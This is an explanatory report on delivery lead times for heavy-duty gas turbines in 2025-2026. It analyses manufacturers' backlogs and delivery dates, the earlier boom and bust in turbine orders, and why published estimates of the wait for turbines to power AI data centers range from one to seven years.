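# Delivery Lead Times for Heavy-Duty Gas Turbines and the Power Supply of AI Data Centers

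## What does a turbine lead time measure, and how long was it before 2024?

A heavy-duty gas turbine is a large stationary engine that burns natural gas to drive an electric generator. In late 2026 these turbines are hard to get. In July, GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, was already taking reservations for 2031 deliveries, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reported that Siemens Energy was still booking orders at a record pace in November. Developers of AI data centers are among the buyers, and some of their campuses cannot start computing until the turbines run. A large data center campus can need a gigawatt (GW) of power, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor, and the biggest planned ones need several.

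### The machines

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, burners heat it, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades that turn a shaft. Engineers design heavy-duty turbines, also called frame turbines, for power plants from the outset. The biggest current models produce roughly 300 to 600 megawatts (MW) each. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, are smaller, usually under about 100 MW, and start faster.

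A simple-cycle plant runs a gas turbine alone. A combined-cycle plant also uses the turbine's hot exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This produces up to 50 percent more electricity from the same fuel, according to the American Public Power Association. Ansaldo Energia's AE64.3A, a mid-size heavy-duty model, has a similar gain, from 78 MW alone to 120 MW in the smallest combined-cycle arrangement, according to Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). But the steam equipment takes extra time to build. American developers in a hurry now favor simple cycle, or combined cycle with a single gas turbine, as Luckow noted in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (2026).

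The number of large turbines that a 1 GW campus needs depends on this choice. When the power company NRG Energy reserved two of GE Vernova's 7HA turbines in February 2025, Power Magazine gave their combined capacity as 1.2 GW, or 600 MW each, including the steam turbine's share. Two would cover the campus, but without a grid connection it would need a third to avoid losing half its supply whenever one unit stopped for repair. A simple-cycle plant needs more turbines. Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean manufacturer, sells a 380 MW turbine, according to Cook (2026); three of those make 1.14 GW, and a spare brings the total to four. The count is similar for a proposed 9.2 GW project in Ohio, which could take 24 to 30 heavy-duty turbines, or about three per gigawatt, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

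### The steps of a purchase

A purchase now usually begins with a slot reservation agreement, a paid contract that holds a place in the factory's schedule before the buyer signs a firm order. Malakoff, a Malaysian power producer, reserved manufacturing and delivery slots for two large Mitsubishi turbines before it had finalised the plant's construction contract, according to The Exchange Asia's *Malakoff Partners With Mitsubishi Power For Turbine Supply At New Power Plant*. The delivery date in such an agreement can be tentative. The draft that Maritime Electric (2025), a Canadian utility, filed for two aeroderivative units has only a "target delivery schedule", which holds as long as the buyer causes no delay.

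The firm order comes next and commits both sides to the sale. S&P Global reported in June 2026 that Siemens Energy aims to convert reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average. For the same turbine, a lead time counted from the firm order is therefore shorter by that much than one counted from the reservation.

A finished turbine has a shipment date and a delivery date, which are probably only weeks apart in most cases. In a contract from the boom around 2000, General Electric (whose power business is now GE Vernova) sold four turbines to ODEC, a Virginia electricity cooperative. General Electric promised to ship the equipment by set dates and owed damages if major components shipped late, though it also carried the risk of loss until the equipment reached the nearest usable rail siding or truck stop.

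Installation takes much longer. Power Magazine reported that GE Vernova estimates a heavy-duty turbine might need another 18 months of site work after it leaves the factory, compared with about six months to commission an aeroderivative turbine. GE Vernova's customers therefore expect machines that ship in 2030 or 2031 to enter service in 2032 or 2033. Worker turnover can extend this further. Construction contractors have had to hire thousands of extra people because workers leave for better-paid jobs on gas export terminals, chip factories and data centers, according to Power Magazine. The plant reaches commercial operation when it begins regular supply.

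One purchase shows how much a measured lead time depends on which steps are counted. In January 2025 Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 announced plans for data center power plants around seven 7HA turbines, which they held under a slot reservation agreement. They planned first service by the end of 2027. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reported that deliveries were to begin in late 2026, and Chevron's chief executive gave much the same dates at a conference that S&P Global covered that March. In 2026 Microsoft agreed to buy 2.67 GW for a data center in west Texas, from a plant with at least seven large GE Vernova turbines and several smaller units, according to Fortune's *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (2026). By then the target was 2028. Argus reported in *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) that Engine No. 1 had locked in about 4 GW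 of turbines within the previous three years, before it partnered with Chevron. It must have made that commitment between mid-2023 and January 2025.

| Counted from | Counted to | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement, January 2025 | First planned delivery, late 2026 | Just under 2 years |
| Announcement, January 2025 | First planned service, end of 2027 | Almost 3 years |
| Announcement, January 2025 | Microsoft's time frame, 2028 | 3 to 4 years |
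| Earliest possible commitment, mid-2023 | First planned delivery, late 2026 | About 3.5 years |
| Earliest possible commitment, mid-2023 | Microsoft's time frame, 2028 | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

Every row appears to describe the same set of turbines, and all the end dates are planned dates. A firm order signed after January 2025 would give a lower figure than any of these.

The Korean contract that Cook described in March 2026 is simpler but has the same ambiguity. Doosan will supply three turbines for plants that should start commercial operation in December 2029, three years and nine months later. If site work takes 18 months, as in GE Vernova's case, the turbines would have to arrive around the middle of 2028, so the wait for delivery would be a little over two years.

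### What takes the time in manufacture

A few parts determine how quickly a turbine can be built. The rotor discs start as forgings, huge pieces of alloy pressed into shape, and few forges can handle pieces that large. The blades just behind the burners work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. They survive because they have a heat-resistant coating and internal cooling channels, which foundries form by casting the blades around ceramic cores. Few suppliers can do this casting and coating.

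Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), says the limit is in the manufacturing system, not turbine technology, and that the industry needs more castings, factory space, assembly capacity, and skilled people. Noble also warns that casting and coating take deep expertise, so manufacturers that bring in new suppliers too quickly risk poor quality and shorter component life.

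GE Vernova's preparations give some idea of the delays. Power Magazine reported that the castings and forgings the company will receive in 2027 are for turbines it will build in 2028, and that it began to hire and train workers about a year before it raised its annual output rate from 15 to 20 GW. The order in which a factory builds turbines also matters. Mitsubishi's plant at Takasago in Japan used to assemble turbines in the order customers bought them, so it often switched between models. It now aims to build five to ten of the same model in a row.

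New turbines also compete for parts with turbines already in service. GE Vernova had 130 HA-class machines running in mid-2026 and another 195 under contract. A machine that runs continuously needs a major overhaul every four years. Siemens Energy is investing in ceramic cores and casting in Florida, but its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said the vast majority of those parts would go to the existing fleet. Aeroderivative turbines also compete with airlines, which need similar components for their engines, as Noble pointed out in a Megaproject (2025) article.

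These steps explain why a turbine takes a year or more to make, but most of a five-year wait must be time in the queue. Foley & Lardner, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, put global orders at 110 GW and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW. Ansaldo provides a comparison from outside the main queue. It had been absent from the American market for more than 30 years when it announced an order for eight AE64.3A turbines in July 2026, and it scheduled the first deliveries for 2027. The AE64.3A is much smaller than a 7HA, so the comparison is loose.

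### The wait before 2024

The usual figure for the years before 2024 is 18 months to two years from order to delivery. The dated evidence is indirect but consistent with this. In March 2025 Bill Newsom, chief executive of Mitsubishi Power Americas, said that delivery times had doubled "in the last year or so" and that a new order would not arrive until at least 2028, according to McDonnell (2025), in *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren't ready to bet on the AI boom*. Half of that wait of at least 34 months is 17 months, and because 2028 was the earliest possible year, the earlier norm was probably somewhat longer. Two months later an unnamed manufacturer still quoted S&P Global one to two years across all its models, although Noble was by then quoting five years or more. The manufacturer's figure looks like either the old norm or a count from a late step in the purchase.

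Waits were short because factories had spare capacity. General Electric took orders for 75 gas turbines in 2017 but shipped 102, and it warned that the world market could fall to 30 GW in 2018, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018*. According to Luckow, American buyers ordered an average of less than 10 GW of heavy-duty turbines a year over two decades, then 51 GW in 2025. Worldwide, Noble counts orders for 399 turbines totaling 58.2 GW in 2024 and 846 turbines totaling 100.3 GW in 2025. Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global in *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that annual demand had tripled from its pre-pandemic level.

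### The boom of 1997–2002 and its collapse

There was a similar queue in 2000. That July, some analysts were warning that a customer who ordered a turbine then would wait until 2004 for it, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Benchmarks* (2000). *Benchmarks* predicted no power shortage, because New England and Texas already had more new plants than they needed, and elsewhere a developer with permits could team up with a company that held turbines.

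The buyers were mostly merchant developers, companies that built plants to sell power on the open market without a utility's guaranteed customers. Annual turbine sales passed 60 GW, against a peak of 9 to 10 GW in the mid-1980s, according to an industry history in RICHES's *Footnote to History*, a page from a University of Central Florida archive. Manufacturers rationed their factory space and demanded reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits, much as they do now. By 2001 the merchant developers planned to add 380 GW to an American fleet of 750 GW, in an industry whose demand grew by 2 or 3 percent a year, wrote Sansom and Schaal, in *Why it happened?*

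Developers then began to drop planned plants. Platt, in *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, blamed high gas prices, the California power crisis, the collapse of the energy trader Enron, too many plants in some regions and the withdrawal of credit. By Sansom and Schaal's count, developers dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity within six months of the October 2001 announcement of a federal inquiry into Enron. Industrial Info Resources, in *The Status of U.S. Combustion Turbine Generation* (2004), put the total cancelled or shelved over two years at 238 GW, or 1,800 turbines.

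Modern Power Systems reported in 2002 that General Electric expected its American turbine orders and shipments to fall by 80 percent or more within two years, and had announced about 2,500 job cuts. The company's worldwide sales of large gas turbines fell from 362 in 2002 to 208 in 2003, according to its *Certain Sections of Management's Discussion and Analysis of Results of Operation*. The queue also shrank, and at the end of 2003 the company's energy business planned to deliver 70 percent of its unfilled product orders within a year.

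The same accounts show that customers who broke their contracts paid General Electric termination fees that added $0.9 billion to its profit in 2002 and $0.6 billion in 2003, net of costs. These fees complicate the usual explanation that cancelled orders caused the harm. Deposits and fees can protect a manufacturer when a buyer cancels, but they do less for a factory that has nothing to build for the next ten years, which seems to be the loss that executives remember. Newsom recalled unsold inventory, unused factory space and laid-off employees as well as cancelled orders. A second slump followed in 2017, when General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts and a smaller manufacturing base.

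So when orders surged again, the manufacturers hesitated. Tim Holt of Siemens Energy's executive board told McDonnell in March 2025 that everyone in the business had lived through at least two booms and busts, and that it was hard to commit hundreds of millions of dollars on a "gut feeling" about AI. None of the big manufacturers had announced a new factory. Mitsubishi Power planned to raise output by about 30 percent. Newsom admitted that demand called for more, but the company limited the increase because Newsom expected technology companies to order turbines they would never need. All three manufacturers have since raised their targets, though they are seeking most of the extra output from their existing factories.

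## What have the three largest manufacturers said about delivery dates?

Turbine manufacturers usually give the delivery year they are currently selling rather than a lead time in years, so the wait must be counted from the date of the statement. In March 2025, Mitsubishi Power was offering new buyers delivery in 2028 at the earliest. By mid-2026, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi were both selling turbines for delivery in about 2031, and a Siemens Energy sales executive had mentioned delivery slots in 2030 and 2031.

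| Date of statement | Manufacturer | Statement | Wait for a new buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Mitsubishi | New orders arrive in 2028 at the earliest | At least 2 years 9 months |
| December 2025 | GE Vernova | About 10 GW still open for 2029 | 3 to 4 years |
| April 2026 | Siemens Energy | Delivery slots in 2030 and 2031 | Just under 4 to almost 6 years |
| July 2026 | GE Vernova | Now reserving 2031 deliveries | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
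| July 2026 | Mitsubishi | Five years | 5 years |
| August 2026 | Siemens Energy | Three years or more | At least 3 years |

GE Vernova's waits run from slot reservation to turbine delivery. Mitsubishi's March 2025 date was for a new order. None of the waits includes site work.

### Mitsubishi and Siemens Energy

Mitsubishi's five-year wait in July 2026 means delivery in mid-2031. The delivery date for a new buyer had slipped by about three years in 16 months, despite the company's plan to raise its output. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), mentions that the parent company, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, was modernizing its turbine production in spring 2026 to meet demand from AI data centers.

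Siemens Energy's two statements are harder to reconcile. "Three years or more" in August would allow delivery in the second half of 2029, before any of the slots the sales executive described in April. Part of the gap may come from measuring lead time from different points. If the August figure starts at the firm order, which comes six to 12 months after the reservation, delivery would be three and a half to four years after the reservation, in 2030. The August figure also has no upper limit and may include smaller models that arrive sooner. The April dates are probably the better guide for a buyer of a large turbine, because they refer to delivery slots that a customer could take. Given the company's record orders in November, its queue has probably not become shorter since.

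### GE Vernova's contracts and expansion

GE Vernova reports every quarter how many gigawatts of gas turbines it has under contract. The total combines the order backlog (firm orders not yet delivered) with slot reservations, and includes both heavy-duty and aeroderivative turbines. It more than doubled in the year to June 2026.

| End of | Gigawatts under contract | New contracts in the quarter (GW) |
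| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 55 | 9 |
| September 2025 | 62 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 83 | About 24 |
| March 2026 | 100 | About 20 |
| June 2026 | 116 | 20 |
| September 2026 | About 123 | About 12 |

The totals up to December 2025 are from GE Vernova's earnings releases (2026), and those for March and June 2026 are from its July earnings call. Figures marked "about" are estimates. The company shipped roughly 3 GW a quarter until mid-2026, so new contracts must have exceeded the growth in the total by that much. The September estimate is based on the results of 28 October 2026, which, according to ServerNews, showed 52 GW of new turbine agreements since January. About 40 GW of these were signed in the first half of the year, which leaves 12 GW for the third quarter. If the company shipped the 5 GW it had planned for that quarter, the total rose by about 7 GW.

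GE Vernova (2026) told investors on the July call that the 116 GW in June consisted of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations. Three months earlier, it had 44 GW of firm orders and 56 GW of reservations. The company expected firm orders to overtake reservations by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company counts a project as a firm order only when the customer has a firm path to meeting the schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. Some of the 63 GW of reservations may therefore be for projects that still lack a pipeline or a contractor.

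GE Vernova's available delivery dates moved later as the total grew. On 9 December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) told investors that it had about 10 GW left to sell for 2029 and expected to be largely sold out for 2030 by the end of 2026. At an investor conference in 2026, when the total stood at 100 GW, GE Vernova (2026) said deliveries ran mostly through 2030 and were "starting to trickle into 2031". In July it expected that by year-end it would be mostly sold out through 2030 and would have sold more than half of its 30 GW for 2031. Strazik said talks about 2032 were active but would not predict when customers would sign for that year.

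These forecasts have tended to be low. In October 2025 Strazik expected the total to approach 70 GW by December, according to Utility Dive. In early December the company estimated 80 GW, and the actual figure was 83 GW. In July it forecast at least 125 GW for the end of 2026, and in October it raised the forecast to at least 130 GW.

The company has raised its production targets at the same time. Output was due to rise from about 3 GW a quarter to 5 GW in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 20 GW a year. The December 2025 plan added 4 GW a year from two existing factories. Half would come from Belfort, France, which would make more of an older 90 MW model. It is less efficient than the newest turbines, but the company has built more than 1,000 of them and could make more without new capital spending. The other half would come from Greenville, South Carolina, where a new labor contract allows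 regular weekend shifts and the company was installing most of about 400 new machines over two years. In July it confirmed its target of 24 GW for 2028 and set a target of 30 GW for 2030.

Strazik said the company could reach 30 GW in its existing factories, though it would need more than the 400 machines. It had already secured significant capacity from its suppliers, and customers' down payments would cover the cost. But the new target did little for anyone still looking for a turbine. On the call announcing it, Strazik also said that most of the 30 GW for 2030 would be sold by the end of 2026.

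### How long the queue is

These figures allow a rough check on the 2031 date. At the planned rate GE Vernova would ship 10 GW in the second half of 2026. It would ship another 20 GW in 2027, since Strazik promised at least 30 GW over the six quarters from July 2026. The targets give 24 GW for 2028 and 30 GW for 2030, and halfway between them is 27 GW for 2029. The sum is

10 + 20 + 24 + 27 + 30 = 111 GW

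by the end of 2030. The remaining 5 GW of the 116 GW would take two more months at 30 GW a year. A buyer who joined the back of this queue in mid-2026 would therefore see a turbine leave the factory in early 2031, a little over four and a half years after the reservation.

Dividing the contracts by current output, a common shortcut, overstates the wait by more than a year because it assumes that the factories never expand. It gives 5.8 years (116 divided by 20), which would put the end of the queue in the spring of 2032. On the July call, Joe Ritchie, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, recalled that GE Vernova had previously linked expansion to a similar ratio, saying it might expand further if contracts exceeded about five times annual capacity.

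The same method fits the December 2025 figures reasonably well. The company then had about 80 GW under contract and 10 GW still available for 2029, for a total of 90 GW. Its plans imply about 84 GW of output from 2026 through 2029, if the extra 4 GW a year began in 2028. The 6 GW difference is about three months of production at the 2028 rate, and customers may already have reserved that much for 2030.

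The result depends on the assumptions that the company meets its targets and that customers keep their reservations. The table shows how the result changes when only one of these assumptions changes.

| Assumption | Current contracts finish shipping | Wait from mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova meets its targets and no one cancels | Early 2031 | 4.7 years |
| Output reaches 24 GW in 2028 and then stays there | Mid-2031 | 5.1 years |
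| Output stays at 20 GW | Spring 2032 | 5.8 years |
| Customers cancel a quarter of reservations | Summer 2030 | 4.1 years |
| Customers cancel half of reservations | Early 2030 | 3.6 years |
| Customers cancel all reservations | End of 2028 | 2.5 years |

Cancellations could change the wait more than a missed output target. If output stayed at 24 GW, the wait would grow by about five months, but if customers gave up half of their reservations, it would shrink by about a year. The last row is an extreme case, not a forecast. Counting only firm orders gives the same result, so including reservations changes an estimate considerably.

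Mass cancellation looks unlikely in the near term, partly because customers have already made down payments on turbine orders and reservations. Those payments, together with orders for grid equipment, were the main reason working capital added $6.4 billion to GE Vernova's cash in the second quarter of 2026. The contracts are also spread over about 100 customers in 26 countries. While turbines are scarce, the company can also resell any canceled slot. If demand fell sharply, many customers would probably cancel at once, as they did after 2001. GE Vernova might then also drop its plans for 30 GW a year, and the wait would shorten by less than the table suggests.

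The calculation simplifies by treating every contract as part of one queue. GE Vernova was signing customers for 2031 before it had sold every 2030 slot, so some buyers in mid-2026 could still get an earlier date. Different machines also have separate queues. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines and 52 heavy-duty ones, and Strazik gave the example of an aeroderivative unit that ships 24 months before a heavy-duty one. If the smaller turbines do ship that much earlier, the wait for heavy-duty turbines must be longer than the overall average. The largest model family, the HA, makes up more than half of the gigawatts under contract, so for a campus developer who wants those machines, 4.7 years is more likely to be too short than too long.

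### Did orders slow in late 2026?

GE Vernova signed about 12 GW of new contracts in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 20 GW in each of the first two quarters. It signed the same amount in the third quarter of 2025 and twice as much in the fourth quarter of that year.

GE Vernova's total orders can rise while fewer new turbine customers sign up. *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) reports that orders across all the company's businesses reached $29.3 billion in the third quarter, up 96 percent on a year earlier. Second-quarter orders were $24.2 billion. The total counts only firm orders, and many of the turbine orders in late 2026 were due to come from reservations that customers had signed in earlier quarters. It also includes grid equipment, wind turbines and maintenance.

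The drop may be due to weaker demand or to GE Vernova having few early delivery slots left to sell. Orders signed in the third quarter were mostly for 2031 delivery, and Strazik had said in July that future orders would depend on how many years ahead customers were ready to commit. One quarter is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and a few large deals can shift a quarterly total.

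Rising prices are not conclusive evidence of strong demand either. ServerNews reported that the company expected its average price per kilowatt for 2026 to be nearly 50 percent higher than in 2025. But the prices in new firm orders partly reflect what customers agreed to when they reserved, sometimes several quarters earlier. The average also depends on the mix of equipment, and it rose in the second quarter partly because customers bought more aeroderivative turbines and more steam equipment for combined-cycle plants. The record orders at Siemens Energy are better evidence that demand across the industry has held up.

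The slowdown has not yet shortened the wait. In the third quarter, GE Vernova signed contracts for more than twice the capacity it planned to ship. It expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of December, which implies about 12 GW of new contracts in the fourth quarter as well. Its factories should ship 101 GW from 2027 through 2030, leaving 29 GW for 2031, almost all of that year's output. Someone who reserves a turbine in January 2027 would then get it around the end of 2031, about five years later.

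In July Nigel Coe, an analyst at Wolfe Research, had suggested to Strazik that 2031 would be nearly full by year-end. Strazik would commit only to "more than 50%". Coe's estimate is closer, since even the earlier forecast of 125 GW would fill about 80 percent of 2031.

Strazik also predicted that the total under contract would keep growing through 2027. With output at 20 GW, the total will grow if new contracts exceed 20 GW. The company is on course to sign about 64 GW in 2026, so new contracts could fall by two-thirds and the total would still rise slightly. The wait could nonetheless begin to shorten, because output is due to rise in 2028 and again by 2030.

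## Why do published estimates differ by several years?

Analysts, researchers and journalists have estimated the wait for a gas turbine at one to seven years, a much wider range than manufacturers' delivery dates in 2026. Most of the difference arises because some estimates are for small turbines and others for large ones, and because the longest probably include the time until the whole power plant operates.

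In S&P Global's *US gas-fired turbine wait times as much as seven years* (2025), Bobby Noble of EPRI estimated waits of five to seven years, the consultant Paul Sotkiewicz three to four, and an unnamed manufacturer one to two. In March 2026, Noble published separate figures for large and small turbines. A month later, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie gave six years in *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* (2026). In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the wait at three to four years, up from about 18 months in the past, in *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026). In the trade press, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin as data centers rush to turn on* gives a much lower range of 12 to 36 months.

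| Source | Date | Turbine class | Counted from | Counted to | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noble, in S&P Global | May 2025 | Unspecified | Order | Unspecified | 5 to 7 years |
| Sotkiewicz, in S&P Global | May 2025 | Unspecified | Joining the queue | Unspecified | 3 to 4 years |
| Unnamed manufacturer, in S&P Global | May 2025 | All models | Unspecified | Unspecified | 1 to 2 years |
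| Noble (EPRI) | March 2026 | Large | Order | Delivery | More than 5 years |
| Noble (EPRI) | March 2026 | Small | Order | Delivery | 18 to 36 months |
| Wood Mackenzie | April 2026 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | 6 years |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | June 2026 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | 3 to 4 years |
| Tom's Hardware | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Unspecified | Unspecified | Delivery | 12 to 36 months |

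Only two of the eight rows state the turbine class and when the lead time starts and ends. Three of the eight come from Noble, so the rows are not all independent. The seven-year figure has also spread without attribution to Noble. News From The States, reporting on a Kentucky ruling that approved two gas plants, gave waits of up to seven years "depending on the model of turbine".

### Large and small turbines

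Noble's two estimates from March 2026 show the effect of turbine size most clearly, because the author, the date, and the start and end points used to measure lead time are the same for both. A large turbine takes at least two years longer than a small one, partly because of a shortage of large forges, Noble told Utility Dive (2026).

The range in Tom's Hardware is close to Noble's figure for small turbines. The article applies the range to gas turbine manufacturers in general, but it is about on-site generators, such as those at xAI's Memphis data center and the 29 turbines of 34 MW each that OpenAI ordered for Abilene, Texas. The range is therefore of little use to a buyer of a 400 MW turbine.

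Turbine size may also explain an apparent contradiction in Noble's article. Noble gives a lead time of more than five years for large turbines, but also predicts that "four- to five-year" lead times will continue and that a turbine ordered in March 2026 would on average begin operating in 2031. If a large turbine ordered then took five years to arrive, it would reach the site in spring 2031 and, after the 18 months of site work that GE Vernova estimates, start up in late 2032. The 2031 date is therefore probably an average that includes smaller machines.

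It is hard to get 2031 by averaging over individual turbines. Of those sold in 2025, 70 percent were under 100 MW, so the average unit would arrive in about three years and could be running by early 2030. Averaging over megawatts works better. If large turbines made up three-quarters of the capacity ordered, and small ones took 2.25 years (the middle of Noble's range), the average wait for delivery would be

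0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2.25 = 4.3 years

and the average megawatt would start up in the second half of 2031, after 18 months of site work for large turbines and six for small ones. That fits both of the other statements. The three-quarters is an assumption, since Noble says only that the most advanced large models accounted for more than half of the megawatts. Noble may also have been rounding loosely. In April, Noble's figure for a large turbine was about five years, which is the better one to use.

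### Where the count starts and stops

A single purchase can produce almost any of the published lead times for large turbines, depending on which dates mark the start and end. The utility Ameren Missouri is buying three Mitsubishi 501JAC turbines for a 2,100 MW combined-cycle plant at West Alton. The dates come from sworn testimony to the state regulator, *Direct Testimony of Christopher A. Stumpf* (Stumpf, 2026). Ameren asked for bids in March 2025, signed a reservation that September and signed the final contract on 31 March 2026. It expects the major equipment to arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2029, and the units to enter service one after another between the second quarter of 2031 and December 2031.

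| Years counted from | To first delivery | To last delivery | To first unit in service | To last unit in service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for bids, March 2025 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Reservation, September 2025 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Final contract, March 2026 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

The delivery dates may not be the earliest Mitsubishi could have offered. Ameren needed dates that suited its construction schedule, and site work starts only in June 2027.

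The plant will also take longer to finish than GE Vernova's figure of 18 months for site work. The last unit will enter service about two years after the last delivery, and the gap for the first unit may be nearly three years. Builders are scarce too. Ameren approached nine contractors able to take on the whole project, and only two showed interest, so it decided to manage construction itself. An estimate that runs to the start of service therefore includes delays from shortages of both construction labor and turbines.

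This probably accounts for the seven-year figure. Noble said manufacturers were quoting five to seven years in February 2025. But Bill Newsom of Mitsubishi Power told McDonnell that March that a new order would arrive in 2028 at the earliest, which could mean a wait of about three years. Noble's range is a good estimate of the wait for a working plant. West Alton's units are due to start a little over six years after February 2025, and two Kentucky plants also fit the range. The sister companies Louisville Gas and Electric (LG&E) and Kentucky Utilities (KU) reserved a GE Vernova turbine for their Mill Creek 6 unit on 27 August 2025 and expect commercial operation on 1 June 2031, according to LG&E and KU's *Mill Creek Unit 6* (2026). Their other plant, Brown 12, should enter service in 2030. The companies had agreed by February 2025 to pay $25 million for its place in the factory schedule,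 according to their engineering chief's testimony to the regulator, *Direct Testimony of Lonnie E. Bellar* (2025).

Brown 12 is the weakest of the three examples. The Kentucky regulator had decided in November 2023 that the plant should be ready in 2030, so the date did not depend only on the turbine queue. Intervals this long also occurred before turbines were scarce. GridLab's *The New Reality of Power Generation* (2025) lists announcement dates and planned operating years for 20 American gas plants or units. Dominion Energy announced a replacement unit at Urquhart, South Carolina, in March 2021 and planned to run it in 2028. Turbines took about two years to arrive at that time, so most of the interval must have had other causes.

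Wood Mackenzie's six years makes most sense as the wait until a plant starts operating. Its release also describes order books as sold only through 2027, which would seem to leave turbines available in 2028, but that description probably counts only firm orders, not reservations. At Wood Mackenzie's estimate of manufacturing capacity, factories would take until the second half of 2027 to build the 110 GW that were on order at the end of 2025. Wood Mackenzie also expects developers to order turbines in 2026 for plants that open by 2030, which would be impossible if every turbine took six years.

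Wood Mackenzie analyst Aurora Tenorio later gave Channel NewsAsia delivery dates of 2030 and 2031 for the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). When that report appeared in November, even the end of 2031 was only about five years away. Six years from April 2026 is spring 2032, when a turbine delivered in late 2030 would be starting up.

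SemiAnalysis may have counted from the firm order instead of the reservation. Three to four years from June 2026 means delivery between mid-2029 and mid-2030, but in July 2026 GE Vernova was reserving 2031 deliveries. Counting from the firm order, which at Siemens Energy comes six to 12 months after the reservation, would explain most of this gap. SemiAnalysis may also have included smaller turbines. For a whole combined-cycle plant, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give four to six years in some regional markets, so their upper figure matches Wood Mackenzie's.

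### How much waits have lengthened

An estimate from 2023 should be shorter than one from 2026, and Mill Creek shows roughly how much. LG&E and KU are building two nearly identical units there, both with GE Vernova turbines. They fixed the turbine price for the earlier unit, Mill Creek 5, shortly after a regulatory decision in November 2023, and GE Vernova (2024) announced the order the following April. In early 2025, Bellar expected the unit to start operating in summer 2027, about 3.6 years after the companies fixed the price. Mill Creek 6 should take 5.8 years from reservation to operation.

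The wait grew by about two years for buyers who committed less than two years apart. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found a similar increase in lead times for combined-cycle plants in general, from three and a half years in 2023 to five in 2025, according to Oil & Gas 360 (2026). Turbines probably don't account for all of that increase, since the schedule for Mill Creek 6 allows four years for construction alone.

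Publication dates do not explain why the 2026 estimates differ. Noble, Wood Mackenzie and SemiAnalysis published theirs within about three months of each other, and the most recent estimate was the shortest, even though manufacturers' delivery dates were moving later.

Georgia Power's order for Plant Yates shows how long one buyer actually waited for delivery. The utility told Utility Dive that it ordered three Mitsubishi M501JAC turbines around the time of its 2023 plan update, which it filed on 27 October 2023, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission. Georgia Power (2025) announced the first delivery on 15 August 2025, about 22 months after the filing. The second turbine had arrived by 15 December, about 26 months after the filing (Georgia Power, 2025). The exact order date is not public, so the actual waits could differ by a few months. The first unit was due online by December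 2026, more than three years after the order.

West Alton will use the same turbine model. Its first delivery is due 27 months after the contract, or 33 months after the reservation, and its last is due a year and a half after the first.

Georgia Power ordered the turbines for Plant Yates just before waits began to climb, so their delivery time is a poor guide to the wait for a turbine ordered now. No buyer who ordered in 2025 has yet waited two full years, so every five-year figure for the current boom is still a forecast. Waits measured from completed deliveries will also look too short for some time, because the first turbines to arrive from the 2024 and 2025 orders will be the ones with the shortest waits.

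### Favored customers and resold turbines

Two other explanations are plausible but have less evidence. The first is that established customers may get earlier slots than newcomers. Entergy, a utility group that is building seven gas plants for a Meta data center in Louisiana, told Utility Dive that it has long-term agreements with major manufacturers and that they set prices when it entered the queue. But Ameren is also an established utility, and Siemens Energy did not bid for its order.

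The published estimates do not show that new buyers wait longer. Sotkiewicz's estimate of three to four years was specifically for buyers "not already in the queue", and it is shorter than the five to seven years Noble gave in the same article. Two projects on GridLab's list better suggest that some buyers are favored. LG&E and KU proposed Mill Creek 6 for 2031. About five weeks later, in April 2025, the developers of Homer City, a 4.5 GW plant in Pennsylvania, announced it for operation in 2028 or 2029. The Homer City developers had probably secured turbines before their announcement, in which case the difference is due more to timing than to favor.

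Resale could also shorten the wait, since a buyer can take over another customer's slot or buy a used machine. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention "surging turbine availability" on the secondary market, but EconoTimes describes strong demand and rising prices for used equipment. In April 2026 the supplier PROENERGY announced a sale of 13 generator sets of 50 MW each to Crusoe, a data center developer. PROENERGY builds them around overhauled aircraft engine cores and planned delivery by summer 2027, a little over a year after the announcement. That is shorter than the 18-month minimum in Noble's range for small turbines. None of these sources gives a comparable delivery time for a resold heavy-duty turbine, so resale cannot yet explain why estimates for large machines differ.

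### What the sources gain

Manufacturers can win orders by quoting short lead times. The unnamed manufacturer that gave S&P Global an estimate of one to two years also warned that buyers who delayed would wait longer. But long lead times make it easier to charge higher prices and demand deposits, so manufacturers do not always benefit from understating them.

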